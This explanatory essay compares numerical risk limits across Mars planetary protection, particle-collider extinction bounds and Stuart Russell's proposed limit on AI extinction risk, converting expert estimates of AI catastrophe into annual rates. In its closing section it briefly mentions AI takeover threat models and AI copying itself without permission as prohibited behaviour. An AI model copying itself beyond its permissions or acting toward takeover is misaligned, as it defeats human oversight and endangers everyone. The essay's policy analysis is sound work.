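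Engineers sterilized the lander with dry heat, first as separate components and then as a whole. They took about 250 samples at each of six stages of assembly and testing to estimate how many microbes remained to be killed. NASA still estimated the contamination risk with Sagan and Coleman's formula. In *Methodology for Assessing the Probability of Contaminating Mars*, North, Judd and Pezier (1974) proposed extending the formula to use detailed information about the microbes.

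Viking's biologists set a limit of one in a million on the chance of contaminating their instrument, 100 times stricter than the limit for the planet. They assumed that any microbe inside the instrument would grow, whereas one on the Martian surface probably would not. Wolfson reports that the landers would have needed sterilization even if the estimated chance of growth on Mars had been much lower, because the instrument still required it.

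A budget divided this finely can still miss an important route to contamination. In *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model*, Chamberlain (1967) splits the risk of a planned Mars mission (unrelated to the later Voyager probes) into a tree of possible failures, down to gas from the steering jets and fragments from a meteorite strike. Chamberlain admits that the chance of having overlooked an important route could be larger than the tiny allowance left for unforeseen ones. The same objection applies to any very low limit on the probability of AI extinction that a developer claims to meet by adding up known dangers.

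### Ten orders of magnitude

The most disputed input was the chance that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars. Sagan and Coleman had used 1 in 100. In 1967 Horowitz and colleagues argued that COSPAR should abandon its standards, because growth was very unlikely and microbes sealed inside a spacecraft would almost never get out. Sagan and colleagues replied that a crash could scatter the contents of a spacecraft and that thin layers of liquid water might form on Mars in the mornings. They considered the relevant probabilities uncertain by factors of 100 or more, and thought the burden of proof should fall on anyone who wanted to relax the rules.

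Later estimates were much lower. The National Research Council's *Excerpts from the 1978 Report* (1978) recounts that an expert review in 1970 estimated the chance of growth at 3 in a billion, with less than one chance in a thousand that it exceeded 1 in 10,000. NASA chose one in a million for Viking. After the landers found strong oxidants and no organic compounds in the soil, the 1978 committee recommended less than 1 in 10 billion for most of the surface. It multiplied six rough guesses to get this figure, including 1 in 100 for enough liquid water and 1 in 10 for surviving repeated freezing. The committee gave the figure "reluctantly", and only because COSPAR's rules required one.

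Estimates of the chance that microbes would grow on Mars, made between 1964 and 1978, varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude, according to the National Research Council. For a fixed risk budget, lowering the estimate 10,000-fold permits 10,000 times as many microbes on the spacecraft. Whoever chose the estimate therefore largely decided how clean a spacecraft had to be, and the limit of one in a thousand did little to constrain that choice.

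The formula also treated each released microbe as an independent risk, although much of the uncertainty was about Mars itself. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that Mars can support microbes from Earth, and that if it can, any microbe released there would spread. If 1,000 landers each release one, the total risk is 1%, because either all of them contaminate the planet or none does. Treating the releases as independent, each with a 1 in 100 chance of contaminating Mars, would make contamination seem practically certain. For totals as low as one in a thousand, adding the risks errs only on the side of caution, but any mistake the experts make about Mars would affect the estimates for every mission.

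### Recommendations without inspectors

COSPAR could recommend a limit but could not stop a launch. *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) attributes the figure of one in a thousand to a 1967 treaty. This appears to be a mistake, since the Outer Space Treaty of that year requires countries to avoid harmful contamination but gives no number.

Secrecy made it hard for either superpower to check how much risk the other was taking. The Soviet Union limited what it revealed about its procedures, and NASA could not freely share some of its sterilization research because the work took place at an American biological warfare laboratory. One of the papers that Sagan and colleagues answered in 1967 argued that Soviet spacecraft might already have exposed Mars to microbes, and that this was a reason to drop the standards. If one country had already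 used up the budget, restraint by the others would have achieved little, but nobody could establish that from suspicion alone.

### Counting spores instead

In 1981 Barengoltz and colleagues, most of them at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed removing the probability limit from American policy. They objected mainly that the inputs, especially the chance of growth, were too uncertain, and that each mission's allowance depended on a guess about how many others would follow. An Academies committee had also condemned assigning probabilities to things that were "qualitatively unknown".

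In 1984 COSPAR adopted a new system that sorts missions into five categories by destination and type, with requirements ranging from none for a trip to Mercury to strict controls for a spacecraft that returns from Mars. In 1992 another committee, in the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, recommended that people stop trying to calculate the probability of contamination. To show how little the old method was worth, the committee gave an example in which a spacecraft could carry nearly 100 billion microbes and still meet the limit of one in a thousand. The example assigns the whole world's limit to one spacecraft. With Viking's allowance the number would be about 10 billion, which is only slightly more reassuring.

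The committee thought microbes from Earth had almost no chance of multiplying on Mars, but that even dead ones could confuse a search for life. It therefore based its requirements on how clean the Viking landers had been. Under the rules the National Research Council described in 2006, an ordinary lander could have up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. A lander that looked for living organisms could have no more than 30, or at least the parts that handled its samples had to be sterilized. Landers going to places where microbes might thrive faced similar requirements.

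Technicians can check a spore count before launch or apply a heat treatment with a known effect, but nobody could check the old probability. The spore limit applies to each spacecraft separately, however, so 60 ordinary landers could carry 18 million spores in total and all comply. The new rules also kept some probabilities. An orbiter could avoid extra cleaning if it had at least a 99% chance of staying in orbit for 20 years and a 95% chance of staying there for 50. These periods start at each launch, so the rules no longer have a common end date.

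### Bringing Mars to Earth

A spacecraft could also bring Martian organisms back to Earth. Barengoltz and colleagues proposed strict containment of any unsterilized sample but gave no numerical limit. The figure often quoted today is a one-in-a-million chance per mission of releasing an unsterilized Martian particle into Earth's environment. Viking's biologists chose the same number to protect a single instrument.

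This limit applies to the release of a particle, whether or not the particle is harmful. To cause damage, the particle would have to contain something alive that could survive and spread on Earth. The chance of that is at least as uncertain as the chance of growth on Mars, but the limit does not depend on it. Engineers can test how well a container prevents release by dropping it, heating it and checking its seals.

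Because this limit applies to each mission, it also requires no forecast of the number of missions and no agreement between countries, but like the launch limits, it does not cap the total risk. The combined chance of release would reach about one in a thousand after 1,000 missions at the limit.

### The Mars budget applied to AI

The reference scenario lasts 20 years, the same length as COSPAR's period from 1968 to 1988. If the limit of one in a thousand covered the whole AI industry over that time, the permitted total probability of extinction would also be one in a thousand. The other rows of the table show the permitted total if a regulator borrows a number from Mars exploration and applies it to each developer or model.

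| Limit borrowed | Applied to | Total extinction risk permitted over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| COSPAR's 1 in 1,000 | the whole industry | 1 in 1,000 |
| COSPAR's 1 in 1,000 | each developer | 1 in 200 |
| COSPAR's 1 in 1,000 | each model | about 33% |
| Viking's 1 in 10,000 | each model | about 4% |
| sample return's one in a million | each model | 1 in 2,500 |

Scientists would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of contaminating Mars to explore it. None of these numbers was meant to apply to human deaths, and the same probability of extinction would mean eight million expected deaths.

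To use the first row, a regulator would need a closing date as well as a total. Mars had a natural closing date, because contamination would matter less once biologists had finished their experiments. Extinction would matter whenever it happened, so any closing date for AI would only end an accounting period. The budget would then start again, as a limit per human lifetime does with each generation. If a limit of one in a thousand were renewed every 20 years, the total risk could reach about 5% in a thousand years.

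The regulator would also have to forecast how many developers and models there will be, and decide how to divide the budget among them. Dividing it equally among the 400 models in the scenario gives each a limit of 1 in 400,000. If developers released 800 models and the regulator did not revise the limit, the permitted total would double to 1 in 500. COSPAR reserved a modest 12% for other countries, but gave them no way to obtain more if many began Mars missions.

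Finally, someone has to record how much of the budget each participant has used, and Viking's larger allowance shows how this can go wrong. A Mariner spacecraft that has flown safely past Mars can no longer hit it, which seems to free its allowance for the next mission. If an AI regulator likewise reassigned a model's allowance whenever the model retired without causing extinction, the full budget would appear available again each time, because anyone checking it would have survived. Developers could then release the 400 models one after another, each using the full one in a thousand, and the total risk would be 33%, the same as with a separate limit for every model. A developer could fairly return part of an allowance if an assessment before release had found the model safer than expected, but not because the model had turned out to be harmless, since humanity would already have taken the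 risk.

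## Particle colliders: an extinction limit per experiment or per year

Physicists discussed numerical limits on the probability of destroying the world long before anyone proposed one for AI. Kent traces the discussion to Los Alamos, where scientists building the first atomic bomb considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. In an interview published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would not have gone ahead with the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made up the figure.

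Compton's limit had no clear unit. If it had applied to each explosion separately, the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 could have carried a total risk of 0.6% without exceeding it.

The question came up again in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. This time physicists published detailed calculations, and Kent used them to ask how small the risk would have to be to be acceptable.

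### Black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets

The public debate began with letters to *Scientific American* from readers who feared that RHIC would create a black hole. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the idea in a published reply but mentioned another speculative danger, a particle called a strangelet. Journalists began calling, and Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the possible disasters.

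Jaffe, Busza and colleagues published a revised version of their report as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They concluded that the collisions could not create a black hole because gravity in them would be at least a billion trillion times too weak. They also considered whether a collision could push empty space into a more stable state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have already collided in a comparable way about 10^47 times in the part of the universe from which the effects would have reached us. RHIC would add about 200 billion collisions, so its chance of causing such a change is at most about 2 in 10^36.

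Strangelets were harder to rule out. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, and a strangelet would also contain a third, the strange quark. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract a nucleus, absorb it and keep growing. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, say the result could be a strangelet with the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 meters. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless in ordinary matter, because it would gather electrons like any other nucleus. Physicists expected any strangelet to be positive. They also thought RHIC's collisions were far too hot to produce one, which Jaffe and colleagues mention has been compared to making an ice cube in a furnace.

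### The published bounds

Both groups also looked for evidence that did not rest on theory alone. Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon, which cosmic rays have bombarded for about five billion years without turning it into strange matter. Dar and colleagues objected that a strangelet made there might move fast enough to break apart in the lunar soil, whereas one made at RHIC could be almost at rest. So they considered head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see the explosions.

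Dar and colleagues derived a limit per collision, while Jaffe and colleagues gave a probability over RHIC's planned ten-year life. The table converts both, using the planned rate of 20 billion collisions a year.

| Evidence | Most risk per collision | Most risk per year | Most risk in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dar: stars, if the Earth's destruction is fast | 1 in 10 quintillion | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 million |
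| Dar: stars, if it is very slow | 1 in 100 quadrillion | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Jaffe: iron hitting lunar iron at lower energies | 1 in 10 sextillion | 1 in 500 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Jaffe: gold-like nuclei hitting lunar iron at lower energies | 1 in 100 quadrillion | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Jaffe: iron hitting lunar iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 20 quadrillion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |

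Gold-like nuclei hitting iron on the Moon at the same energy come closest to matching RHIC's conditions, but these collisions are too rare to give a useful bound on the risk.

These numbers are also less secure than they look. Each lunar bound is the risk at which cosmic rays would have made an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon. Kent notes that the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so ruling out a risk with 95% confidence would mean tripling each lunar bound. Jaffe and colleagues found a loophole in the bound from stars. A strangelet that decayed after a fraction of a second would disappear long before it reached a star, but might live long enough at RHIC to start growing.

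Jaffe and colleagues did not think this mattered much, because they relied mainly on theory. Still, the first version of their paper described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they tightened the bound tenfold, removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

### From expected deaths to an annual limit

Kent multiplied the 1 in 50 million bound by the world's population to get 120 expected deaths. Alvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the bound, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent defends it with two standard assumptions, that society should not prefer a gamble to its average outcome and that a disaster killing many people is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. On those assumptions, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

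Kent then guesses that most people would accept fewer than about ten certain deaths for the sake of RHIC. To count as negligible, the risk would have to cause far less than one expected death, so the probability of extinction for the whole experiment would have to be far below 1 in 6 billion. Of the bounds in the table, only 1 in 50 billion is below that figure, and it still allows 0.12 expected deaths.

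For an annual limit, Kent turns to British policy on radioactive waste. Operators had to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year for the people most exposed. Kent takes a typical accident of this kind to kill about five people, and scales the limit down for an accident that would kill everyone:

(1 in 1 million per year) × 5 ÷ 6 billion ≈ 1 in 1 quadrillion per year

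Kent considers even this too lax, because people usually want extra protection against very large disasters. Dar's main bound is two million times higher.

Kent's limit is so strict almost entirely because the conversion turns a limit on individual risk into a limit on expected deaths. The original rule, taken literally as a limit on each person's risk, would permit a one in a million chance of extinction per year, about a billion times more than Kent allows. The assumed number of deaths has a much smaller effect. If a typical waste accident killed 300 people instead of five, Kent's method would give a limit of 1 in 20 trillion per year.

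### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. For a rough estimate, Kent supposes that humanity could last another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living for 100 years:

10 billion × 1 billion ÷ 100 = 100 quadrillion future lives

This is ten million times the present population (rounded to ten billion). If each future life counts as much as a present one, the limit becomes ten million times stricter, or about 1 in 10 sextillion per year.

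The limit depends heavily on the forecast number of future lives. If humanity could expect only another 10,000 years, there would be a trillion future lives, and the limit would be about 1 in 100 quadrillion per year. Kent leaves out settlement of other planets, and including it could make the limit far stricter.

British radiation policy offers some support for counting future people, since it requires protecting them at least as well as people today. But buried waste would harm people who exist in the future, while extinction would prevent them from existing, and Kent concedes that it is hard to say who suffers that loss. Kent suggests asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, if the planet remained habitable. People who answer no have little reason to accept the stricter limit.

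### Benefits, asteroids and other objections

Kent's limits leave out the benefits of the experiment. RHIC might have led to a discovery that saved many lives, and the chance of that was not necessarily smaller than one in a quadrillion. Kent accepts that such benefits could justify a risk, but not that they could make it negligible. The laboratories had claimed that the risk was negligible, and nobody had argued publicly that the knowledge was worth the danger.

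Another objection is that limits this strict would stop many ordinary activities as well as colliders. Kent replies that physicists could have substantially lowered the bounds on RHIC's risk with more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments. That might have delayed the machine, but Kent does not think every interesting experiment has to go ahead.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, considered comparing an experiment's extinction risk with the risk from asteroids. An asteroid ten kilometers across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Allowing for the chance that humanity would survive, the extinction risk is about one in a billion per year, and an experiment would pass the "asteroid test" if its risk was lower. Dar's main bound, one in 500 million per year, is twice the asteroid risk, and Stuart Russell's limit for AI, one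 in 100 million per year, is ten times the asteroid risk.

Kent rejects the test because an unavoidable risk does not excuse adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. Ten machines running at once could also each pass the test while together adding almost ten times the risk from asteroids.

### One in a quadrillion per what?

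Kent states the limit per year, but a regulator could apply the same number to a collision, an experiment or a whole research programme. The table assumes ten machines like RHIC, built one after another, each running for ten years.

| One in a quadrillion applies to | Risk permitted per collision | Risk permitted per experiment | Risk permitted for all ten machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| each collision | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
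| each year | 1 in 20 septillion | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| each experiment | 1 in 200 septillion | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 1 in 100 trillion |
| the whole programme | 1 in 2 octillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 1 quadrillion |

The collision is the natural unit for the physics but a poor one for a risk limit. CERN expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to produce about 100 quadrillion proton collisions in each of its two main detectors. A limit of one in a quadrillion per collision would therefore permit the almost certain destruction of the Earth.

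A limit per experiment requires deciding when an experiment ends. The calculations assumed that RHIC would run for ten years, but *The many lives of RHIC* (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026) reviews a quarter of a century of its operation. If RHIC had kept to its planned collision rate for 25 years, Dar's main bound would have risen from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 20 million. An annual limit would have allowed the total risk to grow with each extra year, while a limit per experiment would have required either a lower risk in each remaining year or a new decision.

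Successive colliders also differ. The LHC's heavy-ion experiment would use beams about 30 times as energetic as RHIC's, and natural collisions are much rarer at higher energies. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller at the LHC. With a similar number of collisions, their bound becomes about 1 in 1,000 over ten years, and they recommended finding better evidence. The true risk may not have risen, but a regulator who had approved RHIC on this evidence could not simply have approved the LHC on the same grounds.

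When many organizations run the hazardous activity, they must either share one annual limit or each receive their own. Over 20 years in the reference scenario, a shared limit would permit a total extinction probability of 1 in 50 trillion, while separate limits would permit 1 in 10 trillion.

### The case for the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's safety review set no acceptable probability of catastrophe. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10^31 in the visible universe. They concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC.

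The count for the Earth is not very reassuring by itself. If each programme had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the planet, the Earth would have had a 37% chance of surviving 100,000 of them. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives a bound from the Earth alone of about 1 in 60,000 for ten years at a proposed higher collision rate. In Kent's terms, that allows about 100,000 expected deaths. A bound based on all the stars would be below even Kent's strictest limit, if collisions in stars are a fair comparison.

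Ellis and colleagues therefore spent much of their review comparing cosmic-ray collisions with collider collisions. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. They argued that electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and that very dense stars would stop even neutral ones. If these black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed such stars long ago. RHIC's results also strengthened the case against strangelets, because its collisions behaved like a hot furnace, as theorists had expected.

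*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists never published a probability of a black-hole disaster at the LHC. But Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the LHC's safety review, mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10^40 at an Oxford conference.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A probability that small is much lower than the chance that somebody has made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only if its argument is sound. The full probability is

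P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if so, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the possible flaw alone contributes a risk of 1 in a million. The overall risk is then about 1,000 times the reported figure.

Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Dar's argument has about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

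The collider debate produced several errors. Tegmark and Bostrom published *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They noted that the Earth's survival is biased evidence, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. They used the Earth's relatively late formation to derive a new bound of one in a trillion per year, which they called "reassuringly small". Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the date of the Earth's formation is no evidence about the risk, and that one in a trillion would in any case be very inconsistent with radiation policy. Kent's own paper misstated one of Brookhaven's bounds as 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, until Johnson tried and failed to reproduce the figure.

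NASA made a similar mistake with more conventional engineering. Before its plutonium-powered Cassini probe flew past the Earth in 1999, the agency estimated a 3 in a trillion chance that a software error would send it off course. Cassini passed safely, but Johnson notes that within weeks NASA lost another spacecraft at Mars because some of its software used English instead of metric units.

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below about 0.15%. Under Kent's limit of 1 in a quadrillion per year, that chance would have to be below 1 in 100 billion per year.

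The weakest point of the objection is that nobody knows how to estimate that chance. A flaw in a safety argument does not make the machine dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues had already said that losing their lunar and stellar evidence would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Ord and colleagues accept that the chance could be very low, but want an argument that it is. To the worry that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since no argument for its safety is infallible, they reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

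Several independent arguments can reduce the problem, because all of them would have to fail. Ord and colleagues praise the LHC's black-hole analysis for combining three arguments: that black holes would evaporate; that any stable ones would keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth; and that dense stars rule out the remaining dangerous cases.

The risk from a flaw in a safety argument also does not add up like the risk from separate collisions. If ten colliders all relied on one argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, a flaw could add at most 1 in 1,000 to their combined risk, compared with up to about 1 in 100 if each relied on a separate argument that was equally likely to be flawed. Closing a collider after one year instead of ten might barely reduce this risk, because a serious enough flaw could cause extinction in the first year.

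## Stuart Russell's limit for AI: one in 100 million per year

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed limiting the probability of extinction from AI to about one in 100 million per year, a level he thinks people would accept. With eight billion people alive, that is about 80 expected deaths a year. Russell supports the number by comparing AI with asteroids and nuclear meltdowns, and contrasts it with experts' estimates that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of ending in disaster. Most of those estimates have no time period, so it is hard to say how far they exceed an annual limit.

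### Asteroids and meltdowns

Russell made the asteroid comparison on December 2, 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk from AI should be no worse than "the background risk that we face from asteroids and so on". NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that the judge later barred testimony about extinction scenarios from the trial.

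The asteroid figure is about right. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff's collection of base rates for extinction from AI, quotes an estimate of about 1 in 77 million per year for the probability that an asteroid will end human life or permanently destroy civilization. It also gives a much higher number, 1 in 1.5 million per year, for an asteroid large enough to threaten mass extinction. But asteroids that size hit the Earth only about once in 100 million years, so the higher number appears to be a probability per century mistakenly listed as a yearly one. Divided by 100, it becomes 1 in 150 million per year, which is close to Russell's limit.

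The words "and so on" could extend the background risk to every natural danger. For that total, Freitas-Groff lists estimates from 1 in 100 million per year, based on how often mass extinctions happen, to 1 in 200,000 per year, based on how long the Neanderthals lasted. A limit equal to the natural background could therefore be up to 500 times as high as Russell's.

Russell made the nuclear comparison in a newspaper interview around the same time. Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, quotes him as reasoning that if the acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. His meltdown figure is 1,000 times stricter than the American limit on core damage. If he had started from that limit and tightened it by the same factor of 10 to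 100, he would have reached between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year.

Russell has also changed the starting figure without changing the result. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell told a Munich conference in January 2026 that people accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown, and that he again put the limit for extinction at one in 100 million. The meltdown figure seems meant to help an audience understand the limit, which does not really follow from it.

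Tightening the limit by a factor of 10 or 100 is also a small adjustment compared with how much worse extinction would be. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill eight million times as many. Keeping the expected deaths constant would mean lowering the limit from one in ten million per year to about one in 80 trillion per year, which is much closer to Kent's limit for colliders than to Russell's for AI.

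Russell has also suggested a stricter limit, telling the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level of extinction risk would presumably be zero. No developer could show that it had met that limit, and one in 100 million is not much easier to demonstrate. Russell testified that it is very difficult to put any percentage on the risk, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He told Handelsblatt that he would prohibit specific behavior, such as an AI copying itself without permission or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Inspectors could at least look for violations of these rules.

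### How many times too dangerous?

Russell told Whitworth that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The article mentions three company leaders' estimates of the probability of catastrophe: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Dividing 25% by one in 100 million gives 25 million, which is 25 times the top of Russell's range.

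The division treats 25% as the risk for a single year, but none of the three estimates has a period. If the hazard rate is constant, a total probability P over T years corresponds to an annual rate of

−ln(1 − P) ÷ T

A 25% probability corresponds to a total hazard of −ln(0.75), or about 0.288. Spread evenly, that is about 2.9% per year over ten years, or about 0.29% per year over a century. The table shows how far each rate exceeds one in 100 million.

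| Estimate of the total risk | Divided directly by the limit | Spread over 10 years | Spread over 20 years | Spread over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million times | 1.05 million | 530,000 | 105,000 |
| 25% | 25 million times | 2.9 million | 1.4 million | 290,000 |

Russell's range of 100,000 to a million almost exactly matches a 10% risk spread over between a decade and a century. It also matches a risk of 0.1% per year, which is 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion. Whitworth does not report which calculation Russell had in mind.

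At the Munich conference, Russell described AI as "off by a factor of 10m", in Koch's paraphrase. This is 10% divided directly by one in 100 million. The factor was 10 to 100 times larger than the one he gave in the interview, although the limit was still one in 100 million and company leaders' estimates were still around 10% or more. The larger factor is correct if the whole risk falls within one year.

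The estimates have other weaknesses. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that leave many people alive. The 10% to 20% it reports from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton does refer to extinction, but has no date. In the testimony, Russell attributed a 25% estimate to the economist Daron Acemoglu and said he did not know where Acemoglu got it. If only half of Amodei's bad outcomes were extinctions, the excess in the table would fall by slightly more than half. Choosing a century instead of a decade reduces the excess tenfold.

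Some of the estimates are also conditional. Russell told Handelsblatt that AI companies see a 10% to 50% chance of extinction *if* they succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches humans in every respect. He gave about a 25% chance that the necessary breakthroughs will arrive before investors lose patience and the AI bubble bursts. If the chance of extinction after success is also 25%, the combined chance is about 6%. The long-run risk is not much lower, because Russell expects somebody to develop AGI eventually even if the bubble bursts. He hopes a crash would provide a decade of respite, in which case the same risk would come later and its annual average would be lower.

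### More than 10% within a decade

One much-quoted estimate does specify a period. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "&gt;10% within the next decade", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and Fortune (2026) both report. He was publicly agreeing with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

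A 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% per year, or roughly a million times Russell's limit. Hubinger gave 10% as a minimum, so the excess could be larger. A 20% risk over the same period would be about 2.2 million times the limit. That range is narrow compared with what an undated estimate allows. Hubinger's number also refers to the death of all humans, which is the same harm the limit covers.

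The 10% estimate is one person's judgment, and converting it to an annual rate assumes that the risk is the same in every year of the decade, which Hubinger does not believe. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he described the risk from existing models as "low" and was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. If the risk were 0.1% per year for five years and the rest of the 10% were spread evenly over the next five, the annual risk would be 100,000 times Russell's limit at first and about two million times the limit later.

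If the risk from existing models were below one in 100 million per year, every developer could comply with the limit today even if the industry faced a 10% chance of causing extinction within the decade. A regulator would have to assess each new generation of models before anyone built or released it, because this year's compliance would provide little information about next year's. A risk described as "low" could also exceed the limit. Someone who expects a 10% risk over the decade might consider 1 in 100,000 per year low, but it is 1,000 times the limit.

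### One transition or a permanent danger

An annual limit suits a state risk, which grows with time, better than a step risk, which comes from a transition. Russell describes a state risk when he compares a future with superhuman AI to a plane that the whole world boards and that never lands. The system "has to work perfectly for ever", he told Whitworth. A risk that stayed exactly at Russell's limit would take about a million years to add up to 1%.

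Many other arguments about extinction treat the arrival of superhuman AI as a one-time risk. The average annual risk then depends mainly on how many safe years the calculation includes after the transition.

Freitas-Groff deals with this by estimating the probability that superhuman AI causes extinction within ten years of its invention, within fifty years, and ever. The last is a risk per event. Biological warfare shows how this differs from an annual risk. By a rough extrapolation from past attacks, a wartime biological attack has about a 1 in 11,500 chance of killing everyone. Freitas-Groff counts six such attacks in 200 years, so the risk per year is about 1 in 380,000. The annual figure is lower because in most years nobody attacks. Someone who knew that an attack was coming would use the figure per attack, and Freitas-Groff similarly recommends using the risk per event for AI to the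 extent that the danger comes early.

Most of these base rates come from loose analogies, such as human-caused extinctions of large animals or the share of consumer products with serious defects. Their weighted averages are a 1.0% chance of extinction within ten years, 3.8% within fifty years and 5.0% per event. Converted to annual rates, the ten-year figure is about 100,000 times Russell's limit and the fifty-year figure is about 76,000 times the limit. The 5.0% figure can't be converted to an annual rate without a date for the event.

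Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and the averages differ widely. A geometric mean, which a few high estimates affect much less, puts the ten-year risk at 0.007%, or only about 700 times Russell's limit. The result therefore changes about 150-fold with the type of average, but hardly at all with the choice between ten and fifty years.

A calendar year may not be the right measure of time for AI either. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out many of the large animals, and superhuman AI could work much faster. Freitas-Groff therefore also measures time by computation. On this measure, AI has about a 25% chance of doing as much computation in its first ten years as humans had done by the time of those extinctions. Freitas-Groff treats this as certain for the first fifty years. If the danger grows with the amount of computation AI systems do, a fixed limit per year requires them to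 become safer per computation as they speed up.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses an economic model in which humanity faces a single chance of extinction at the end of a set period, rather than an annual risk. If humanity survives, the danger from AI is over. The baseline is a 1% risk after ten years, and Jones also tries periods from 5 to 20 years. Spread evenly over the period, a 1% risk is about 200,000 times Russell's annual limit for a five-year period, 100,000 times for ten years and 50,000 times for twenty. Dividing by the length of the period therefore makes a twenty-year transition look four times safer than a five-year one, even though the chance of extinction is 1% in both cases.

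The length of the period does matter in the model for other reasons. A longer period gives people more years to spend money on safety and leaves them with fewer years of life to lose at the end of it. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Starting from the total risk, Jones suggests that spending 5% to 10% of income on safety each year could be appropriate if the danger is 10 to 20 years away and the spending works well enough.

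At the same value of life, $10 million, removing a one in 100 million chance of death would be worth ten cents a year to each person, which makes Russell's limit look very strict. Jones had also found in earlier work that people might reasonably accept relatively large extinction risks if AI made them much richer and helped them live longer. Russell's limit doesn't account for these benefits. But the $10 million figure leaves out future generations, and it measures what people would pay to avoid a risk, not whether anyone may impose it on them. Russell questions what right developers have to risk human extinction without asking everyone else.

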